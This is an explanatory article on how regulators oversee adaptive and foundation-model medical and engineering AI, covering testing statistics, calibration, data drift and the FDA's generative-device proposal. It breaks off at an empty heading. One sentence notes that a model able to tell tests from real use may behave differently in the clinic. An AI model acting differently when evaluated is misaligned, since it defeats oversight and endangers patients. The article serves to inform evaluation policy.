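# Overseeing Adaptive and Foundation-Model-Based AI in Medicine and Engineering

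## What oversight assumes, and which systems break the assumption

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft decide whether a product is safe enough before it reaches patients or passengers. The maker says what the product is for, tests it and submits the results, and the regulator approves or refuses it. A maker who later wants to make an important change applies again. Artificial intelligence (AI) entered this system as one more kind of software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized about 1,450 medical devices that contain AI, the first in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

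The briefing also states that the FDA judges a device at one point in time and assumes it will stay largely unchanged in use. That assumption is reasonable for a scalpel, but less so for software that its maker retrains every few months or that runs on another company's general-purpose model.

### Two approvals: an eye test and a cockpit warning

IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first AI system the FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a web record that reprints the FDA's summary of the application, shows how narrowly the maker specified the product. It detects "more than mild" retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It uses two photographs of each eye, which must be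 taken with a Topcon NW400 camera.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that the company froze the software before the trial began. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the pictures had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Graders at a specialist reading center judged separate, better photographs of the same eyes, and their grades counted as the correct answers. The company had set two thresholds in advance, after discussion with the FDA. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears, had to exceed 82.5%. Among the 819 people with usable results, the software flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who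 did not (89.5%). The FDA authorized the software in April 2018.

What happens when the maker changes the software? The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) sets out the rule. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker must file a new application before selling the changed device. This application is usually a "510(k)", in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker checks smaller changes itself and keeps records that FDA investigators can ask to see. (Since 2022 US law has also let the FDA approve some planned changes in advance, under a "predetermined change control plan".)

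IDx-DR's maker gave the FDA a protocol specifying which changes would require a new application. The company, since renamed Digital Diagnostics, later filed one, mainly to replace the component that judges whether a photograph is good enough to analyze. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* dates the application to September 2021 and the clearance to June 2022, about nine months later. Without recruiting new patients, the company ran the new version on stored photographs from 850 of the original participants and compared the results with the old version's. Sensitivity was 87.7% for the new version and 87.4% for the old, and specificity was 90.1% and 89.5%. The new version returned a result for 809 people, compared with 819 for the old one.

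Aviation follows much the same sequence, except that the regulator writes the specification. A terrain awareness and warning system gives pilots spoken and visual alerts when the aircraft is in danger of flying into the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017) sets the minimum performance for every unit, the tests that demonstrate it, and the standard the maker must follow when developing the software. The part number must identify the exact software configuration. The maker's quality system must also catch any departure from the approved design that could put the unit out of compliance.

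*§ 21.619 Design changes*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), covers later changes to such a unit. The maker may make minor changes without further approval and keep the model number. A change is major if it is extensive enough to need a substantially complete new investigation. The maker must then give the unit a new type or model designation and apply again.

Both procedures assume that the system in the clinic or cockpit is the one that passed the test, or differs from it only in ways that someone has checked. Even the warning unit doesn't quite fit this assumption, because its terrain database can change in service while its software stays as approved. But a terrain update has a known form and a written procedure, which the FAA requires the maker's manuals to include, whereas most changes that AI systems encounter have neither.

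### Kinds of system

A machine-learning model uses parameters, which are numbers set during training, to turn inputs into outputs. A **locked model** keeps the same parameters in use, so the same input gives the same result. This definition follows the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. IDx-DR was locked when its trial began.

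An **adaptive model** is one that its maker updates after deployment in distinct, numbered versions. FDA scientists Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues use the term this way in *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026). They see versioning as a middle ground because the model can follow a changing environment and evaluators have a clear point at which to test each new version.

A **continually learning model** updates itself from incoming data while in use, with no separate release step. A test describes the model as it was that day, and the next batch of cases may change it. Aviation regulators similarly distinguish "learned" from "learning" AI. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorized any device with an unlocked model, according to the agency's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for its advisory committee.

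Official usage is looser than these definitions. The FDA's glossary gives "adaptive model" as a synonym for a continually learning model. The regulation that covers IDx-DR describes a device with "an adaptive algorithm", although the company had locked the product before testing it. Readers of regulatory documents therefore have to check which sense of "adaptive" is meant.

A **foundation model** is a general model, trained on broad data, that companies use to build many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A foundation model may be locked or unlocked, depending on how its developer deploys it. The company that builds a medical product on the model is usually not the model's developer. As the FDA told its committee, that company may find it hard to learn how the developer trained the model or on what data, yet it remains responsible for the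 safety of the device.

Foundation models that generate text may also meet only half of the definition of "locked". Even when their parameters are frozen, they can give different answers to the same question, often by design, because the software picks each word partly at random. Device regulators mostly don't face this problem yet. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

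### What can change

Four things can change after approval, and it helps to keep them apart because different people control them.

The model's *parameters* change when somebody retrains it. The *surrounding software* is everything the maker builds around the model. In a product based on a language model, this includes the prompt (standing instructions sent to the model with every request), any documents the software looks up and gives to the model, and any tools (other programs the model can call). A maker can change a product's behavior a good deal by rewriting the prompt, without changing the parameters.

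The *population and equipment* supply the inputs, and both can change. A clinic may start to see older patients, or a hospital may buy a different scanner. *Users' behavior* can change too, as when staff get careless with the camera or doctors stop reading the alerts. The FDA recognized this in the rules for IDx-DR's class of device, which require the labeling to explain how user interaction and training affect performance.

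| Kind of system | Parameters | Surrounding software | Population and equipment | Users' behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked model | Fixed | Changes when the maker updates it | Can change at any time | Can change at any time |
| Adaptive model | Change with each numbered version | Changes when the maker updates it | Can change at any time | Can change at any time |
| Continually learning model | Change during use | Changes when the maker updates it | Can change at any time, and feeds back into the parameters | Can change at any time, and feeds back into the parameters |
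| Product on another company's foundation model | Change when that company changes them, unless the product maker can hold on to one version | Prompts, documents and tools can all change, some outside the maker's control | Can change at any time | Can change at any time; free-text input widens what users can ask |

The last two columns barely differ from row to row. Locked models are also exposed to change, and Burgon and colleagues say that they may lose performance over time in clinical settings. The difference between fixed and changing systems is therefore one of degree.

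Some arithmetic on IDx-DR shows how this can happen. In the trial, about 24% of participants had the disease, and 173 of the 238 people the software flagged (73%) had it. Suppose a clinic uses the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 10% of its patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease and the software flags 87 of them. It also flags about 94 of the 900 who don't have it, so fewer than half of the referrals are correct.

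Sensitivity may also fall when a system moves from the laboratory to the clinic. Abràmoff and colleagues note that an almost identical system had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. They attribute the gap partly to measurement, because the clinical study used a more demanding reference standard. They also cite poorer images taken by newly trained staff and a less selected group of patients. These differences in users and population would affect a locked model as much as any other.

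What locking does buy is one suspect fewer. If a locked model's results get worse, its parameters are not the reason.

### Ranking and calibration

IDx-DR outputs yes or no, but many other medical models output a probability, such as a 20% risk that a patient will develop a complication. A probability can be good or bad in two separate ways.

One is discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, so halving every risk would not change it.

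The other is **calibration**, which is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. The FDA's glossary gives the example of a model that assigns patients a 20% probability of breast cancer. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 such patients have the disease. Statisticians often summarize calibration with a straight line:

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(stated risk)

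Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds, a is the calibration intercept, and b is the calibration slope. A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. If b = 1 but a is not 0, the model either overestimates every risk or underestimates every risk. For example, when a = −0.69, the true odds are half the stated odds, so patients with a stated risk of 50% have a real risk of 33%. A slope between 0 and 1 means the model's predictions are too extreme.

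If a = 0 and b = 0.71, a predicted risk of 80% has a logit of 1.386. Multiplying by 0.71 gives 0.984, which corresponds to an observed risk of about 73%. A predicted risk of 5% has a logit of −2.944, which becomes −2.090, or about 11%. A predicted risk of 50% stays at 50%. The model therefore overestimates risks above 50% and underestimates risks below 50%, but patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

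The error still matters to patients, even though a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would not detect it. Suppose a clinic treats everyone whose stated risk is above 10%. It would leave untreated everyone whose stated risk is between about 4.3% and 10%, although their real risks are all above 10%. The patient with a stated risk of 5%, for example, has a real risk of 11%.

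## What testing before deployment can and cannot establish

A few hundred patients are enough to measure a common error. IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 trial participants who had retinopathy, about one in eight, and a second trial of the same size would probably have found a similar share. But if a device harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 900 people will most likely find no harm, and the results will look the same as they would for a device that harms nobody.

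### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and it gets through n independent test cases without failing. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so a tester can look for the value of p at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

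p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases would have been less than 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/n. This is only an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. A single failure among the n cases raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

If an AI system handles 300 clinical test cases without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 1%. But a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures over a million uses, and the test can't rule that out. Lowering that upper bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 cases without a failure, and somebody would have to check the answer to each.

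The same calculation requires more testing for cars, because fatal crashes are so rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock of RAND did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's fatality rate is no higher, its maker would need to drive it about 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years. A fleet of 1,000 would need 15 months. A large company could do that, but only if the software stayed unchanged throughout.

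Testing before deployment cannot practically establish the reliability that aircraft need. Aviation engineers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows that having separate teams write two versions of the software doesn't solve the problem. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But testing can't show that the failures are independent enough, because joint failures are too rare to observe.

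Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Aircraft certifiers therefore rely heavily on other evidence, such as how the maker developed the software.

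All of this assumes that p stays the same throughout the trials. When the maker changes the system, the new version has its own failure rate, which the old trials did not measure. Retraining a model can fix some cases and break others, and the old results don't show how many it broke.

Test results for an old version support claims about a new version only with a further argument. Suppose the old version fails on at most 1% of cases, and the new version gives a different answer from the old on at most 2%. The new version can fail only where the old one also failed or where the two differ, so it fails on at most 3% of cases. The maker can measure how often the versions differ without knowing any correct answers, which makes the comparison easy to run. But the result is weak, because the limit on the failure rate has tripled. To show a failure rate of at most one in a million, the maker would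 need millions of comparisons to establish that the two versions hardly ever differ.

### Cases that the test leaves out

The rule of three also requires the test cases to be a fair sample of what the system will encounter in use, and a larger n does not make the sample fair.

BEACON is a model in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern that warns staff when a patient's circulation or breathing is likely to fail. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) describe a system for logging every prediction a medical AI makes. They ran it alongside BEACON for 114 days and collected about 224,000 records from 212 patients. They then selected the records from the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, when the predicted risk should have been high.

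The predicted risk depended heavily on the age of the patient's last lactate test. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen.) The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

This probably happens because doctors order blood tests when they are worried. In past records, patients tested recently tend to be in trouble and those not tested for a long time tend to be stable, so the model's risk score falls as the last result gets older. A doctor who sees the score fall may be reassured even though the patient has not improved.

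BEACON's developers had anticipated this problem and tested for it by resampling their test data to imitate evenly spaced measurements. They found only a minor effect. But they had also excluded every time point at which a lactate or blood pressure measurement was missing. They counted those points as ambiguous, presumably because they identify circulatory failure partly by a high lactate level and could not be certain of a patient's state with measurements missing. The score was misleading at exactly those points, so even ten times as much test data, filtered in the same way, would have missed the problem.

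The finding comes from one hospital, and only 72 patients contributed records from before a circulatory failure, so the size of the drop may differ elsewhere. But other tests can miss a drop in the same way, because testers need a correct answer for every case, and the cases where that answer is hard to get are often those where the model also lacks information.

Also, 16.5% of all alarms in the logs sounded in the first hour after admission, when doctors are already at the bedside. The hospital now holds those alarms back. Scoring predictions one at a time would not have shown that these alarms were a nuisance, since an alarm can be correct without giving the doctor any new information.

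### What foundation models add

A retinal photograph is a narrow kind of input, whereas a patient typing into a chat window can ask about anything, in any words, and change the subject halfway through. The usual way to test a device is on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. In its 2026 discussion paper on generative devices, quoted in Eglovitch (2026), *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA concedes that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for this method.

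A product built on a foundation model may also perform many tasks, each with its own failure rate. Suppose the maker tests 300 cases, ten for each of 30 tasks, and finds no failures. Ten cases without a failure show only that the failure rate on a task is below about 26%. The 1% ceiling still holds for the product as a whole if users request the tasks in the same proportions as in the test, but it gives little assurance to someone who uses the product for only one task.

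A large language model can also give different answers to the same question. Noori and colleagues measured this variation at the University of California San Diego's health system, which uses a model to help report how well it treats severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. US hospitals have to report this, and doing so by hand means working through each patient's record in up to 63 steps. The hospital's software asks the model each question about the record several times and takes the majority answer.

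Over three months, the researchers logged 3,766 model calls and compared the repeated answers for 48 patients. Two answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time on average. For 83.6% of the patient–question pairs, every answer was the same. Agreement was highest when the model only had to find a documented fact, reaching 100% on whether the patient was pregnant. It fell to 88.4% on whether the patient had severe sepsis. The model gave conflicting answers for 36.6% of patients when asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left the hospital.

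These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would score 100%, and taking a majority vote would not correct it. Inconsistency makes a single test run harder to interpret. If a model fails a particular case 5% of the time, a tester who runs the case once has a 5% chance of seeing it fail, while one who runs it 20 times has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure. The rule of three still applies to the average failure rate, because a random answer to a random case is still a fair trial, but it can't identify the patients for whom the product's answer changes from run to run. An FDA advisory committee recommended in 2024 that makers of generative devices report repeatability as well as error rates, and the San Diego figures suggest that repeatability should be reported by question.

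Test data can also leak into training data. Developers train foundation models on enormous amounts of text, which may include published exam questions and public test sets with their answers, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Futurism described a study in *JAMA Network Open* in which small changes to the wording of medical exam questions sharply lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may cope better, but testers who use public questions still have to rule out memorization, and the surest way is to use unpublished cases.

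Some products go further and act as agents, which means that they plan a series of steps and use other software to carry them out. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time and one failure spoils the task, the whole task succeeds only about 90% of the time. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, point out that failures often come from the way an agent's planning, memory and tools interact, so testing each part separately will miss them. They sorted 262 papers on how to validate such systems. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system stays valid over time, while 105 dealt with how it behaves when tested. (The count shows where researchers have worked, and does not measure how good the work is.)

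Testers cannot rely on a good result if the model can distinguish a test from real use, because it may behave differently in the clinic.

### Success on simulated cases

AI can still do extremely well on medical tests. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the set was 304 interactive challenges based on the journal's cases, and a panel of 21 American and British doctors solved 19.9%.

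The test's rules partly explain the size of the gap. The doctors were all generalists, and they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. In a clinic, a doctor with a puzzling patient would normally turn to all three or refer the patient to a specialist, so the gap there may be different.

The study was not designed to test whether patients would be better off with the system. A simulated patient is a case that someone has already prepared, with a known diagnosis. A real patient may leave out the symptom that matters, and the nurse may be too busy to enter the result. A clinician also has to decide whether to believe the system, and may ignore it when it is right.

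According to Medical Device Network, the FDA similarly holds that retrospective tests and static benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases) help establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device behaves in a changing clinical environment.

### The FDA's proposal for generative devices

In August 2026, the FDA described how it might handle these issues in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. The comment period closed on October 19.

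The proposal has little precedent. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had still not authorized a generative device. But in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics counts a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, that uses a language model to handle the conversation and a fixed protocol to govern the treatment. They seem to disagree about what counts as a generative device.

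The paper starts by plotting risk on a grid. One axis is what the product does. At the low end, it provides information, such as a heart disease risk score, without suggesting any action. Further along, it directs someone to act, then acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the far end it acts alone. The other axis is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

According to Innolitics, the FDA places suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department high, even though the product only supplies words. It also considers prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports the FDA's view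 that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make a directive answer any less directive, so a maker may not be able to move a product down the grid that way.

The grid is sensible. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) likens it to the existing international standard for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. But the law firm Covington observes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA does not say how much evidence is needed for each region of the grid, or how the regions correspond to its three existing device classes.

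Evidence before approval would come in two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. The maker would test the finished product as users will meet it, and could not simply cite scores for the foundation model underneath. Benchmarking means large numbers of tests outside the clinic, covering whichever of ten elements suit the product. Innolitics lists them with the weaknesses that each should probe:

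| Group | Element | What the tests would probe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger | Sending people to urgent care too late, or too readily |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Giving way to manipulation or hostile prompts; refusing legitimate requests |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence where the evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Errors on guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
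| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Wrong doses for weight or kidney function; accepting implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language the patient can't follow; pressure; encouraging blind trust |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Different answers when the tester repeats, rewords or reorders a case |
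| Generalizability | Subgroups | Worse results for some dialects, reading levels or populations |
| Agentic conduct (agents only) | Multi-step action | Missed tool errors; irreversible steps without a human check |

The robustness tests would catch the kind of inconsistency that appeared in San Diego. Leaked test data is harder to deal with, because publishing a benchmark makes it easy to compare products but also lets developers train on it. The paper acknowledges this problem, and the law firm WSGR reports that the FDA is asking whether independent bodies could keep test sets confidential.

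Someone also has to mark the answers. At an earlier meeting, Badano, an FDA scientist, described expert marking as clinically relevant but expensive and subjective, and automated marking as useful if carefully overseen. The paper allows a language model to mark the answers if it is as independent as a human expert would have to be. Innolitics, which sells this kind of work, suggests that experts could mark 1,000 of 10,000 reports and a model trained on their marks could mark the rest.

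The rule of three shows when that would be safe. If the marker misses one failure in ten at random, the ceiling rises only from 3/n to about 3.3/n, which hardly matters. But if it misses every failure of a particular kind, perhaps because it has the same weakness as the product, then clean results provide no evidence about that kind, however many there are. The maker therefore needs to know which kinds of failure the marker misses, as well as how often it agrees with the experts overall.

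Clinical confirmation, the other part, could take five forms. In rough order of rigor, they are:

- *Retrospective evaluation*, which runs the product on the records of past patients.
- *Shadow deployment*, in which the product runs live in a clinic but staff don't see its outputs.
- *Standardized patients*, who are trained actors presenting a set case.
- *Clinician adjudication*, in which clinicians judge how the product handled real cases.
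- *A prospective study*, which follows patients forward under a plan fixed in advance, as IDx-DR's trial did.

The FDA says that not every product would need a prospective study. The BEACON case suggests that a shadow deployment can reveal problems that a retrospective evaluation misses. Whoever assembles the records for a retrospective evaluation decides which moments to leave out, and can repeat the developers' mistake. A shadow deployment uses the data as they arrive, including the 22-hour-old lactate result, although evaluators must take care not to discard those moments during scoring. Staff don't see the product's output in a shadow deployment, so finding out how they respond requires a study in which clinicians use the product.

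The hardest question the paper puts to commenters is how many cases would be enough. Thirty thousand shadow cases without a serious error would put the ceiling on the serious error rate at one in 10,000, which may be acceptable for poison ivy but far too high for stroke. What should count as an error is also unsettled. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA suggests comparing many products with a panel of qualified clinicians, or with the median clinician in practice. Lenz objects that acceptance criteria should follow from a statement of what the device must do, and that the paper does not discuss how a maker should write one for a product with open-ended outputs.

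### Should an AI qualify the way a doctor does?

The FDA says that clinical training and credentialing inspired this scheme "at a high level". Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) had already asked, in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, whether it was time to license medical AI, and in 2026 Patel, who works for Google, and Blumenthal of Harvard had proposed exams, supervised practice and regular recertification. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, summarizes their reasoning that nobody can evaluate every possible interaction with a generative tool before approval. The same is true of medical students, so society tests a sample of what they know, watches them work for a few years, and then lets them see patients as doctors.

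Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel have offered the most concrete proposal for licensing clinical AI. Bergman described it to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. It would then work in the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would receive a license limited to that setting and to certain tasks, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. The license would expire after a year or two.

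The supervised period is the best part of the plan because the reviewed cases come from the clinic where the AI will work. They are therefore a fair sample of the cases it will handle there, and 3,000 of them without a serious error would put the upper limit on its rate of serious errors at that clinic at one in 1,000. Software is also easier to examine than a person in some ways, since testers can run it on 10,000 cases in an afternoon and repeat each one 20 times.

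The exam is a much weaker part. Exams work for people because human abilities tend to occur together. A student who knows which drugs interact has usually also learned to notice when a patient is confused, so an examiner can infer something about skills the exam didn't test. There's no reason to expect the same of a language model. Bressman (2026), who favors licensing, agrees, writing in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can excel at the questions and still invent facts or flatter the user. The FDA's ten elements are better because they go well beyond that kind of exam.

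Being "as good as the median clinician" is a rather low bar for a product that will be used on millions of patients. Doctors make different mistakes, and colleagues often catch them, whereas every clinic using the same model gets the same mistake with the same kind of patient. The maker can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do for doctors, but only after somebody notices it. Doctors can also lose their licenses or be sued, and DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) points out that it's unclear how the comparison with an average clinician would fit with liability when an AI causes harm.

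Lenz has a simpler objection to the analogy. She writes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe verification and validation, which device makers have always had to do, and that the new names may just confuse people. She seems right about the procedure, but the analogy also adds limits on scope, a period of supervised work and a license that expires. A one-time approval has no equivalent of the last two.

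The comparison with licensing doctors fits worst when an AI product changes. A doctor changes little from one year to the next, but a product's maker can replace the model overnight and keep the product's name. The foundation model's developer may also replace it without the maker's agreement. Renewing the license every year or two would not catch these changes unless each new version had to qualify again.

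## How performance drifts when the model stays the same

Requiring every new version to qualify again would catch a bad update, but not a model that gets worse without being updated. A locked model applies the same formula to every case. That formula summarizes how inputs and outcomes were related in the training data, and the relationship may be different a few years later.

### Inputs, outcomes and the link between them

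Let X stand for a model's inputs, such as a patient's age and blood results, and Y for the outcome it predicts. The training data are a sample from P(X, Y), the probability of each combination of the two. That probability splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs, which the model is trained to estimate. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift according to which of these factors change and which stay the same.

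In a *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) doesn't. The model is used on a different mix of cases, but a given set of inputs still carries the same risk. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and now used on younger ones. In engineering, a model might predict bearing failures in a factory from vibration and temperature. If the factory starts running its machines faster, vibration will be stronger than it was in the training data, although bearings fail for the same reasons as before. A model that had learned P(Y|X) perfectly would still give the right risks, but real models learn it well only where they had plenty of training cases, so their predictions may be inaccurate for the new inputs.

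In a *label shift*, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) doesn't. The outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with it look the same as before. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives the clinical example of flu, which is more common in winter. If the factory's supplier started selling better bearings, fewer would fail, but those about to fail would vibrate in the same way as before.

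Bayes' theorem shows what a label shift does to a model's predictions:

odds of Y given X = (overall odds of Y) × P(X|Y) / P(X|not Y)

When only the overall odds of a disease change, every patient's true odds are multiplied by the same number. Guan and colleagues mention a sepsis model moved from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. The overall odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, which is 2.25 times as high. A patient given a 20% risk by the model now has a true risk of 36%. The ranking of patients and the AUROC don't change. On the calibration line, the intercept a becomes ln 2.25, or about 0.81, while the slope b stays at 1.

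In a *concept shift*, P(Y|X) changes, so the same inputs now mean something different. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, point out that the definitions pathologists use to grade tumors keep evolving. The correct grade for a slide may therefore change even though the tissue hasn't. In the factory, a vibration that used to mean failure within a week might become harmless with a new lubricant. This kind of shift can make the model's ranking wrong as well as its probabilities.

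Real changes usually combine several kinds of shift. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* describes how the US Veterans Health Administration's algorithm for finding patients at high risk of hospitalization or death got worse between 2016 and 2021. The outcome became less common, and a smaller share of the flagged patients went on to have it, as expected from a label shift. But the algorithm also wrongly flagged a larger share of the low-risk patients, which a label shift alone can't cause at a fixed threshold. The mix of patients had changed as well, most sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic.

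A worn sensor also fits more than one category. Suppose the factory's vibration sensor starts to read 10% too low. The readings fall, so P(X) has changed. But a reading of 9 now means what a reading of 10 used to mean, so P(Y|X) has changed too, even though the machine has not. The effect on accuracy depends partly on the model. *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings* (2021) reports tests in which swapping up to 20% of the sensor readings lowered the accuracy of three types of neural network by about 3% to 5% on average. Average losses for two other types reached about 10%.

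### When the record changes and the patient doesn't

Hospitals have a problem similar to the worn sensor. A model uses only what somebody has measured, typed in and coded by the time it runs. If nurses start filling in a form at the end of the shift instead of at the bedside, the field may still be empty when the model runs. The software then has to fill in a value, such as an average or the last known value, and a patient who is getting worse can look stable. Late results have a similar effect. BEACON's scores, for example, fell when a lactate test was out of date.

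A switch to new diagnosis codes can reduce a model's performance more than gradual change does. In October 2015, US hospitals replaced the ICD-9 system of diagnosis codes with ICD-10, which has many more codes. An old code that a model used for prediction would no longer appear in new records. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports that prediction performance declined slightly over the years before the switch and fell significantly after it.

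*AI Gone Astray* (2022) describes a steeper fall. Its researchers used public patient data from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to rebuild commercial approaches to predicting sepsis. One model, which used the same kinds of input as a product from the records company Epic, fell from an AUROC of 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, barely better than chance. It was a replica, so the figures don't describe Epic's own product. Mayo Clinic Platform's *lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) attributes the decline to the hospital changing its codes in 2015 and acquiring other hospitals, which brought in many suburban patients.

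### A new test kit at Clalit

A case from Clalit Health Services in Israel shows the steps more clearly, because Clalit found the exact cause. Noori and colleagues describe it in a supplement to their paper on logging.

Clalit uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients its nurses should contact first. The model takes 48 inputs, including diagnoses, medications and laboratory values, and predicts whether a patient will be hospitalized in the next year. Clalit trained it in 2020 on data from 2018, tested it on data from 2019, and began using it after it performed well. Clalit also set up software to monitor the model's inputs.

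One of the inputs is the patient's last result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks into the blood when cells are damaged. In March 2023, Clalit switched the whole organization to a new LDH testing kit that gave different values. A patient last tested in February kept the old kit's value until the next test, so the distribution of LDH values shifted gradually over the following 18 months. The monitoring software raised an alarm in mid-2023, and an investigation traced the change to the kit.

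To measure the effect, the researchers ran the model on past data at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, once with the recorded LDH values and once with corrected ones. By the end, the new kit would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one percentage point for about 1%.

Those errors are small. A patient with a 20% risk might appear to have a 21% risk, which would matter mainly if it moved the patient across the cut-off for a call from a nurse. The simulation measured how far the scores moved, not whether they became less accurate. But Clalit was somewhat lucky in which test changed. Noori and colleagues note that the same drift in an input the model relied on more heavily could have affected its predictions.

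A new test doesn't always shift the data. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) found no shift at two hospitals that had upgraded to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. They did find shifts at another hospital, caused by a change in how many tests staff performed for BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots). Monitoring only for new equipment would have missed those shifts.

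### Four systems over 18 to 24 months

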